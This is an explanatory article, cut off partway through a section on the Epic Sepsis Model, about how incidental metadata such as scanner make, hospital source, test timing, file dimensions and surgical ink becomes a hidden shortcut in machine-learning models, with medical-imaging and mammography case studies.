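# Incidental Metadata as a Hidden Driver of AI Decisions

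## What incidental metadata is and what it means to rely on it

Metadata is information about how data was produced rather than what it shows, such as the camera that took a photograph, the hour at which a doctor ordered a blood test, the file type of a document, or the website that published a paragraph. Machine-learning models learn to use whatever correlates with the right answer in their training examples, and metadata often does. A model built to find broken bones may therefore respond in part to which X-ray machine took the image. Researchers have found this problem in hospital software, credit scoring, image recognition and language models. Their many names for it include dataset bias, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

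The *intended feature* is the property that a model's makers or users want a decision to be based on, such as a fracture line in an X-ray. An *incidental cue* is something about how the input was made, or about its timing, format, storage or source, that nobody meant to affect the decision.

Incidental cues come in four kinds. A device cue comes from the equipment, such as the make of scanner used for a hip X-ray when the task is to detect a fracture. A timing cue comes from when something happened. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives the white blood cell count as an example. Doctors seldom order one in the middle of the night unless something worries them, and patients with a normal count from an unusual hour are, on average, less likely to be alive three years later than patients with an abnormal count. A formatting cue comes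 from the content's encoding or layout, such as the strength of an image's JPEG compression. A provenance cue comes from the content's source. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), the domain in a web page's address usually correlates with the page's format and quality, and the rest of the address with its topic.

### Fields and traces

Some metadata is stored in labelled fields. For example, a digital photograph usually carries Exif tags, which record details such as the camera model and exposure. Anyone can delete these tags, but deleting them doesn't remove the marks the camera left in the pixels. A mark left in the content itself is a *metadata trace*.

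In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use, for traces of the camera that took a photograph. They masked the central 95% of each photograph, so that hardly any of its subject remained, and trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's output. For some encoders, the classifier was right more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers. Removing the metadata fields from a dataset therefore does not guarantee that the information they held is gone.

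### How a cue comes to predict the answer

The simplest way incidental metadata becomes predictive is through pooled data. Developers combine several sources because no single one has enough data, and the share of positive cases differs between sources. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. In the combined data, anything in an image that identifies the hospital is also evidence about pneumonia.

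Metadata can also predict an outcome when people act on their expectation of it before the model makes its prediction. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test, and the order goes into the record whatever the result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only demographic details, facts known at admission and the first day's billing charges. The charges list what staff did and used, but contain no measurements of the patient's body. The models predicted death in hospital with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The published benchmark, which used full medical records including notes, vital signs and laboratory results, reached 0.95. The comparison is rough because the two used different hospitals and patients. Still, a good part of what looks like prediction from physiology may reflect what the staff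 already suspected.

Language models acquire cues in a third way, from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Form and subject go together in that text without anyone arranging it. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) points out that scientific writing tends to be terse and formal and literary writing narrative. Sources also differ in reliability. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers two hypotheses about what happens when a model is given each document's source during pretraining. The model may learn to favor documents from useful sources, or the labels may only help it organize the text, without teaching it which group is better.

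In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo-2, an openly available language model, further training on facts from Wikipedia. They deliberately wrote each subject area in its own sentence pattern, so that form correlated with subject. The largest version they tested, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, but only 40% when the same facts appeared in a pattern from another area. When they kept the pattern and replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. In another example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The experiment shows that a model can learn to link sentence patterns with subjects, but not how often ordinary pretraining produces such links. To investigate that, they tested released models, including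 GPT-4o, and found signs of the same effect on parts of an existing training collection.

None of these routes forces a model to use the cue, since the data usually contains the intended feature too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how *available* it is, or roughly how easily a network can extract it. In its experiments, deep networks relied on easily available features more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that reliance on the cue depended on how strongly it correlated with the answer in the training data.

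### Two hospitals and one misleading score

The usual measure for a model that ranks cases is the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

Suppose hospital A contributes 1,000 scans, 30% of them positive, and hospital B contributes 1,000 scans, 1% of them positive. A model whose only input is the hospital's name gives every scan from A a score of 0.30 and every scan from B a score of 0.01. Together, the hospitals have 310 positive scans and 1,690 negative scans, which makes 523,900 possible pairs of one positive and one negative.

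| Positive scan from | Negative scan from | Pairs | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 297,000 | correct |
| A | A | 210,000 | tie |
| B | B | 9,900 | tie |
| B | A | 7,000 | wrong |

Each of the 219,900 ties counts as half, so the AUC is (297,000 + 109,950) / 523,900, or about 0.78, even though the model used no scans. Within either hospital, all the pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.5, so the model can't help a doctor at hospital A decide which of today's patients to treat.

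The standard safeguard is to test the model on a random part of the data held back from training. That fails here because the held-back scans come from the same two hospitals, with the same two rates of disease, so the model scores about 0.78 on them as well. A larger test set from the same pool would only measure that score more precisely.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general point with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A network did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. At least three rules fit the original images (by shape, by number of white pixels, by position), and no test on images from the same source can show which one the network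 uses. The network had taken a *shortcut*, which for incidental metadata means a decision rule that rests on an incidental cue, works on the training data and fails when the cue no longer matches the answer. Geirhos and colleagues use the word more widely, for instance for a model that recognizes cows by the grass behind them.

The chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues is a real case of the two-hospital example. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Their network, trained on images from both hospitals, reached 0.931 on held-out images from the combined set, but 0.805 on only the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on only the NIH images. The combined score can be higher than both separate scores because AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and most of these pairs include an image from each hospital. By the study's counts, in about 73% of pairs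 the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, performance held up on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the score on the pooled X-rays rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The pooled network's score of 0.931 on the pooled X-rays was therefore misleading, although it still scored higher on the Indiana images (0.815) than networks trained at one hospital (0.725 and 0.756). The Indiana scores have wide margins of error because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

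Testing on data from elsewhere would expose many such cases, but it is still uncommon. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm an independent external test in 173 (24.5%).

### Encoded is not the same as relied on

A score that collapses within each hospital is a strong hint about what a model responds to. A direct answer requires changing the cue and nothing else. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on input *x*. The counterfactual effect of a cue *m* is then

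effect of *m* = average over inputs *x* of [ *f*(*x* with *m* present) − *f*(*x* with *m* absent) ].

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines essentially this quantity for image classifiers. "Present" and "absent" refer to an intervention that switches the cue while keeping the input otherwise the same. Comparing existing inputs that have the cue with those that lack it can give a different answer.

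Comparing a model's average scores at the two hospitals doesn't show whether it relies on the hospital's name. For the model that sees only the name, switching a scan's label from B to A raises the score by 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. A flawless model that reads the scan and outputs 1 for disease and 0 for health has an average score of 0.30 at A and 0.01 at B, so the gap between the hospitals is again 0.29. But switching the label doesn't change this model's output, so the label's counterfactual effect is zero.

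Goyal and colleagues saw the same thing in a network they trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Given enough data, the network did not rely on color, so changing a bar's color left its prediction unchanged. A popular explanation method based on correlations still gave color its highest importance score, 1.0.

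An average can also hide a model's reliance on a cue. If the cue raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average effect is zero even though the model responds to the cue on every input. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for methods that explain text classifiers, therefore grades the methods on effects on individual inputs rather than on the average effect. The harder problem is switching the cue in practice. Changing a label in a metadata field is trivial, but changing a trace may require a second scan of the same patient on another machine, or an edited image that may introduce other changes.

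Because interventions are awkward, many studies instead train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict the cue from the model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the model *encodes* the cue, but it *relies on* the cue only if changing the cue changes the output. It is tempting to infer reliance from encoding. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that a brain-imaging model's internal representations grouped people by the site that scanned them, and took its prediction results to suggest that the model uses site signals instead of disease patterns.

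*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) shows that a probe can succeed even when the model has learned nothing. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), a probe on a pretrained brain-scan model scored 0.948 at identifying the scanning site. A probe on an untrained copy of the same network, with random weights, scored 0.956. The raw scan, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points, gave 0.95 without a model. The probe was detecting site information that was already in the scans.

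Encoding without apparent use also occurs in networks that have learned a task. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examined a network trained to recognize which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. A probe could identify the scanner from the network's internal state with an AUC of 0.91, but the directions the network used to choose a body part were nearly at right angles to those that identified the scanner. When the researchers rearranged the training images so that each body part came mostly from one scanner, the two sets of directions became more aligned. This evidence about reliance is indirect, because nobody changed the scanner behind an image to see whether the network's answer changed. The paper also acknowledges that alignment does not establish which task uses information from the other.

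Failure on a new source also does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, tested eight ways of representing brain scans on 17 public datasets. All eight encoded the type of MRI scan well within each dataset, but for most of them the distinction did not transfer to an unseen dataset. The representations also encoded which dataset a scan came from, but removing that signal by four different methods never improved the transfer. Transfer failed because the distinction between scan types lay along different directions in each dataset, so a rule learned on sixteen of them pointed in the wrong direction for the seventeenth.

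### Three questions to keep apart

The counterfactual effect measures whether a cue changes the output, but not whether the cue *stands in for the answer*. Suppose a scanner's images lower every score by 0.05, for sick and healthy patients alike, in a hospital where it scans both equally often. The cue has an effect that someone should correct, but the model is not using the scanner to guess who is sick. The hospital-name model, by contrast, uses only the hospital's name to guess who is sick.

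Neither result establishes whether the use is *illegitimate*. A borrower's type of phone may keep predicting missed payments among new customers for years, and so pass every test on fresh data, but people may still object to a lender using it to set terms. Machine-learning researchers disagree about why such cues are objectionable. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to see why researchers called a correlation spurious. The most common reason, in 44% of papers, was that the correlation fails on new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that using it does harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). Only 12 papers used the definition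 from statistics, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

These grounds can conflict over a single cue. A doctor's order for a blood test at three in the morning is a good input for forecasting how many beds the hospital will need, but it can do harm at the bedside. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test on a suspicion, gets a normal result and rules the condition out, while the model keeps reporting a high risk because the test was ordered.

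## Medical image models that respond to the scanner, the hospital and ink on the skin

Radiologists miss hip fractures more often than any other finding on X-rays of the pelvis, and a late diagnosis worsens the outcome. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a network to find these fractures and then worked out what its predictions depended on.

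Researchers collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 machines from four manufacturers. About 3% showed a fracture, according to a program that read the radiologists' written reports. The researchers had 19 other facts for each X-ray. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, and whether the patient had reported pain or a recent fall. The other 14 described how the hospital had handled the case, such as the department, the scanner, the technician, the radiation dose and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

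The network had already learned to recognize objects in everyday photographs. It turned each X-ray, shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers condensed to ten. They fitted a simple statistical model on 17,587 X-rays to predict fracture from those ten numbers, then tested it on 5,970 X-rays of other patients. They did the same for each of the other 19 facts.

The models beat chance on all 20 variables. They distinguished the two most common scanner models with an AUC of 1.00 after rounding, and the two most common manufacturers with an AUC of 0.98. They predicted the priority the doctor gave the order about as well as they predicted the fracture itself (AUCs of 0.79 and 0.78). The scanner was also the largest source of differences between the images, larger than anything about the patients.

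This shows only that the images encoded the scanner and the order. But 15 of the 19 facts were also associated with fracture across the whole dataset, and the other four were associated with it on at least one scanner. A model given only the facts about how the hospital handled the case predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the model that had the X-ray. Adding the X-ray to the hospital facts did not improve the prediction.

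### Why the fracture score fell to chance

To find out whether the network was using these associations, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set but not the network. They kept all 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture and varied the fracture-free X-rays used for comparison. In a matched test set, the two groups have the same mix of incidental cues. For each fracture, the researchers picked the remaining fracture-free X-ray that was most similar on the chosen facts.

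| Test set | X-rays without a fracture | Total X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all of them | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Random | a random sample | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on demographics | similar age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on the patient | also similar body mass index, pain and falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Fully matched | also similar scanner, department, priority and other hospital facts | 411 | 0.52 |

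An invented example shows why matching has this effect. Suppose 150 of the 207 fractures came from an emergency-room scanner and 57 from a clinic's scanner. In the ordinary test set, most X-rays without a fracture come from the clinic, so a model that gives emergency-room images a higher score does well. In the matched set, 150 of the X-rays without a fracture come from the emergency room and 57 from the clinic. The same model now ranks 150 × 57 = 8,550 pairs correctly and 57 × 150 = 8,550 pairs wrongly, and ties on the rest, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. The same holds for any score that depends only on the matched facts, because X-rays with and without fractures then have the same distribution of scores. A model that detects the fracture line would still do better than chance.

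The random sample also had equal numbers of X-rays with and without a fracture, and its AUC barely changed, so the increase from 3% fractures to 50% does not explain the lower score. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the network was predicting fracture indirectly, through the patient and hospital facts. The 95% confidence interval on the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may have had a slight ability to detect fractures, but not enough to be useful.

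The table doesn't show how much each fact contributed. Matching on pain and falls also evened out the fracture rates on the two busiest scanners, probably because staff send patients with different symptoms to different machines. Some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore be due to the scanner. No one tested this directly by switching the scanner behind an image and checking whether the score changed. The researchers chose matching as an alternative to editing out the pixels that identify a machine.

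Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem almost entirely. According to Badgeley and colleagues, studies of X-ray models that match at all tend to match on demographics.

A network for the same task can avoid the shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip-fracture model that William Gale and others had built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random sample and the fully matched one. The Adelaide group had twice as many training images, of which 12% showed a fracture, and had partly checked the labels by hand. They also used one network to find the hip joint and crop the image to it, and a second to examine the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The New York network was trained on only 572 fractures, in whole X-rays shrunk so much that a thin crack might vanish. With so little visible evidence of fractures, the incidental cues were easier to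 learn. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to New York, since the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on.

Whether the New York behavior is a fault depends on who uses the score. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system working alone might as well use every clue it can get. But a radiologist combines the score with what the patient says, and has no way of knowing whether the score already reflects the same information. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture. If the software has already tripled the odds after detecting signs of the fall, and the radiologist triples them again, the result is nine times the original odds instead of three. The researchers simulated this by combining the image score with the patient facts as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

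### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and beer

The hip study followed a pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, and the two shared several authors. Besides measuring how pooled data inflated their pneumonia scores, Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from the National Institutes of Health and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. In some images, attribution maps highlighted the small markers that label the left and right side of the body. Networks could also tell whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency room. Departments differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia, so a network can use an X-ray's source to predict pneumonia even when all its data comes from one hospital.

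The COVID-19 pandemic then produced a rush of chest X-ray models, often trained on images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this arrangement a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. The detectors they examined relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and looked accurate until they were tested at a new hospital. The researchers also warn that a good score on outside data doesn't prove that a model relies on signs of disease. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, for example, a model that recognizes portable X-rays will do well at both.

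In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a standard network to predict from knee X-rays whether a person avoided beer. It reached an AUC of 0.73, although knees are not thought to show what a person drinks. The network was using other information in the images that correlated with drinking habits. When the researchers stopped it from using one such cue, it began using others that it had not used before. Removing cues one at a time is therefore unreliable, and the fact that a model does not use a cue now is weak evidence that it won't after retraining.

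### Testing the data before training a model

Matched test sets require a trained model and good records about each image. An easier check, which can be done earlier, is a *control classifier*, a simple model that receives only information that should be unrelated to the answer. If it predicts the answer anyway, the dataset contains a shortcut. The model in the hip study that used hospital facts was in effect a control classifier.

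In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) ran control classifiers on six public collections of mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. They had noticed a problem with one of the collections while preparing to use it to compare quantum and conventional machine learning. Without the check, they would have expected every model in the comparison to score close to 1.0.

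Their controls were deliberately crude:

- The geometry control received an image's width, height, total pixel count and aspect ratio, which it took from the file header without opening the picture.
- The texture control received four overall statistics of sharpness and contrast, after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions.
- The batch control received only the part of the collection that a patient's record belonged to.
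- The identifier control, which they added later, received only the serial number in the patient's code.

Each of these controls should have scored an AUC of about 0.50. Before running any control on the second of the collections described below, the researchers wrote down a rule that work on the dataset would stop if a control scored above 0.60, and would not resume until someone had investigated. This threshold is a practical cut-off with no associated error rate. It was 4.6 standard deviations above 0.50, based on the standard deviation of the most variable control that scored near chance. The researchers also ran a control on age but never let it stop a study, because older women really do have more breast cancer.

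The dataset that prompted the audit came from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Its labels use BI-RADS, a radiology scale on which 1 means nothing suspicious and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. In the team's copy, image dimensions alone separated category 1 from categories 4 and 5 with an AUC of 1.0000. The 1,865 normal images came in three sizes, the 102 category 4 images came in two others, and each of the 24 category 5 images had a unique size. Different export or cropping procedures for the two groups would produce this pattern, though Toufah and colleagues did not see how the files were made.

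They then downloaded a public copy and got a mean AUC of 0.979 over 20 random splits of the data. The small shortfall came from one patient, whose four suspicious images were 1,282 pixels wide, close to a group of normal images 1,284 pixels wide. Whenever she was in the test set, the classifier ranked her images as normal.

Resizing all the images to the same dimensions, as most training software does anyway, did not remove the metadata trace. At 224 by 224 pixels, the texture control still reached 0.847 on the public copy. When a large sharp image and a small compressed one are shrunk to the same size, their pixels still carry traces of the original size and compression.

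The Chinese Mammography Database failed in another way. All of its images have the same dimensions, so geometry scored exactly 0.5000. Texture scored 0.6275, just over the limit, and the team looked for the reason. The database has two parts: 50.9% of the breasts in the first had a malignant tumor, compared with 98.4% in the second. Knowing only which part a record came from predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.7753, much as knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia. The database's creators had disclosed the two parts, but anyone who pools them without allowing for the difference builds this shortcut into the combined data.

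So the team dropped the second part and tested the first again. Geometry scored 0.5000 and texture 0.5810, both under the limit, so the subset passed. They tried the serial number in the patient code only afterwards, and it predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.9926. The list runs in long blocks of one diagnosis. If it is divided into ten equal segments, three consecutive segments contain no malignant cases and the last two are almost entirely malignant.

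A network that receives only pixels can't read a serial number, so it could use this last shortcut only if something visible changed along the list, such as the machine or the period in which staff took the images. Nobody has tested whether this happens. The risk is clearer for software that reads the patient code or the order of the files along with the image. Toufah and colleagues withdrew part of another of their benchmarks for this reason.

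A third collection, CBIS-DDSM, is borderline. Geometry averaged 0.654 over repeated divisions of the data, but scored 0.588 and 0.563 on the official test sets for the collection's two kinds of abnormality, both under the limit. The team acknowledges that it chose to judge by the average after seeing both results. The remaining three collections passed, but the team ran only one or two controls on each, and the Chinese subset had passed two before it failed.

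Control classifiers have also found less dramatic problems in COVID-19 data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that check for one image property at a time and found that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists. The same checks found nothing in three datasets assembled by medical professionals.

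A control classifier tests the data for a shortcut but doesn't measure how far a given model will use it. The test takes minutes and is run before anyone has a promising result to defend, but it finds only the cues someone thought to test.

### Breast-screening software and the machines it depends on

The models described so far were research projects. Hospitals can also buy software that reads mammograms, and some of it performs well in trials. These products usually score each screening visit, and the screening programme recalls women for more tests if their score is above a threshold it has chosen.

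Mia, a mammogram-reading product from the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies, shows how much a recall rate can depend on the decision threshold. Its AUC was 0.95 on 55,916 past screening visits in the Grampian region of Scotland, all on the same model of mammography machine. But at the threshold the company had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test portion, while the radiologists had recalled about 5%. The company had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers, including the maker of this machine, but had not evaluated it on this model of machine.

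The company used some of the Scottish images to set a higher local threshold, which exposed a second problem. Recall held fairly steady on each machine until a certain date, and then jumped. The dates differed from machine to machine, but the image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Before the upgrade, 8.3% to 13.2% of women would have been recalled each month, compared with 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. Nobody had altered Mia, and the first radiologist to read each case recalled women at much the same rate as before.

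Overall recall fell to 13.0% only when the company set separate thresholds for the two software versions. At those settings, Mia would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found in the test portion, compared with 261 for the first radiologist. The evaluation used stored images, so no woman received a needless recall.

A new threshold can correct Mia's problem, because a shift that is the same for sick and healthy women does not change the order of the scores or the AUC. Changing the threshold would not help the hip-fracture model, which ranked patients no better than chance. Computing the AUC separately for each machine distinguishes the two problems. The AUC stays high if the scores have only shifted, and falls towards 0.5 if the model was using the machine as a proxy for disease.

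Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured the shift for three commercial products: Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and Therapixel's MammoScreen. They used mammograms from three Swedish regions, taken on GE and Philips machines. For each product, they found the threshold at which it detected as many cancers as two radiologists reading together. Then they applied the threshold from one manufacturer's images to the other's. The table gives the change compared with using the threshold from the same manufacturer's images, and lists the products by the study's code names.

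| Product | Philips threshold on GE images: cancers detected | Philips threshold on GE images: false alarms | GE threshold on Philips images: cancers detected | GE threshold on Philips images: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | −30% | −78% | +33% | +442% |
| AI-2 | −13% | −39% | +11% | +63% |
| AI-3 | −33% | −70% | +33% | +436% |

The women were similar across the regions in age, breast density and cancer rate, so Schurz and colleagues don't think the patients explain these differences. A clinic that replaced its GE machines with Philips ones and kept the old threshold could get five times as many false alarms. Switching from Philips to GE with the same threshold would be worse for patients, because the clinic would miss up to a third of the cancers it used to find and might mistake the drop in false alarms for an improvement.

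The same study shows how a shift in scores between makes of machine can look like skill at detecting cancer. When the researchers took all the cancers from Philips machines and all the healthy women from GE machines, the products' measured AUC rose. When they reversed the arrangement, it fell. The products had not changed, but they scored images from the two makes differently, and the unbalanced data made that difference look like accuracy. A model trained on such data could improve its predictions by learning to recognise the make of the machine.

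New thresholds don't always solve the problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another product, iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each case from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips, and the differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, breast density and family history.

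With one threshold of 23 for all machines, the software flagged 23.5% of the Siemens cases and 5.0% of the Philips ones. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, but only 2 of 62 on Siemens. Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips cut the total number of flagged cases by almost a third, but the software still missed 8 of the 33 Philips cancers. Cancers had a median score of 28 on Philips images against 75 on Siemens, so the Philips scores covered a narrower range as well as being lower. Blum and colleagues suspect that the software had seen few Philips images in training and suggest that a programme may have to stop using it on such a machine. Their study included few cancers, and they tested the thresholds on the same cases they used to choose them, which tends to overstate performance.

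The direction of the shift depends on the product, so a clinic can't look up a standard correction for its machine. In Sweden, the three products needed a higher threshold on Philips images than on GE ones, while in Switzerland ProFound AI needed a lower one.

An AI system can behave differently even on two machines from the same manufacturer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 women's mammograms from five services of the UK's National Health Service. The system found more cancers than the first radiologist, but it would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. In 2023 the researchers ran it at 12 London sites without letting it influence care, using a threshold set on images from 2016. Its recall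 rate was 11.3% at one of the two services involved, where the first radiologist's was 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first radiologist's was 5.3%. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, which lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC had remained high, at 0.98 for individual breasts, so this again looks mostly like a shift in the scores, though the women and their cancers may also have changed in seven years.

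Changes of this kind are routine in hospitals. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 mammography machines in the UK. Each of the seven models had between two and seven versions of its control software in use. Image-processing styles also differed, and one screening unit had a custom style. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard radiation dose and others 150%. Two to six software versions were always in use at once among the Hologic machines that one physics department had tested over 14 years.

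With so much variety, the average performance across many clinics is a poor guide to performance at the next one. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies of screening software working alone and found an average AUC of 0.890. They would expect the AUC in a new setting to fall between 0.731 and 0.960. Equipment is only one possible reason for such a wide range. The researchers recommend that each screening programme test the software on its own images before using it.

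### The same moles with and without ink

None of these comparisons changed only one thing about a patient's image. The GE and Philips machines imaged different women, however similar the groups were. A skin-cancer study came much closer to a true counterfactual audit, because ink is easy to add.

Doctors often draw around a mole with a violet surgical marker before removing it. Moleanalyzer Pro, a classifier approved for sale in Europe, estimates from a magnified photograph whether a mole is a melanoma. Winkler and colleagues (2019, *JAMA Dermatology*) tested whether the ink affects its output. They compared images of the same 130 moles with and without ink, of which 23 were melanomas and 107 were harmless.

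The classifier raised a false alarm on 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink and on 58 with it. It caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, but only because ink raised its scores across the board. Differences between patients could explain a scanner's effect on a mammogram, but here each mole was compared with itself, so the classifier must have relied on the ink.

Ink would also be a natural proxy for disease. Doctors mark the moles that worry them, so in any collection of clinical photographs, melanomas are likely to have ink around them more often than harmless moles do. A classifier trained on such photographs can learn to use the ink, as well as the look of the mole, to identify melanoma. The experiment shows the effect of the ink, but not how the classifier came to respond to it.

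The researchers then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs. False alarms fell to 3 of the 107 harmless moles, fewer than in the original photographs without ink. The crop had evidently removed more than the ink, and some of what surrounded the moles may have been raising the scores even in the unmarked photographs.

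## A hospital sepsis alert that followed doctors' own suspicions

Ink around a mole is a sign that a doctor was already worried about it. In a hospital record, an order for a test or drug is often a sign of similar worry, and software can use the order before the laboratory produces a result.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information these orders carry. They examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), simply having had the test was associated with whether a patient was alive three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were usually more likely to die. For 22 tests, including cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine checkups, they were less likely to die.

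The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's last test of the same kind). The result, the timing or both improved the prediction of survival for 174 tests, and for 118 of these (68%) the timing predicted survival better than the result did. Three-year survival was 85.4% after a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., while at 4 p.m. it was 93.0% after a low count and 91.4% after a high one. The gap between tests made an even bigger difference. Survival was 78.9% after a normal count taken less than a day after the previous one, but 95.3% after a high count taken after at least a year without a test.

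Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models. Timing also isn't purely a product of human decisions, since some blood values rise and fall over the day. They don't treat timing as noise to remove. The hour of an order reflects the doctor's experience and impression of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record, but an alarm is supposed to give that doctor new information.

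### An alarm trained on the moment of treatment

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want software that warns them early.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of US hospitals use it, though that is close to the share that use Epic's records at all. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

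Version 1 is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that it had 50 inputs. These inputs included test results, vital signs, earlier hospital visits and medication orders.

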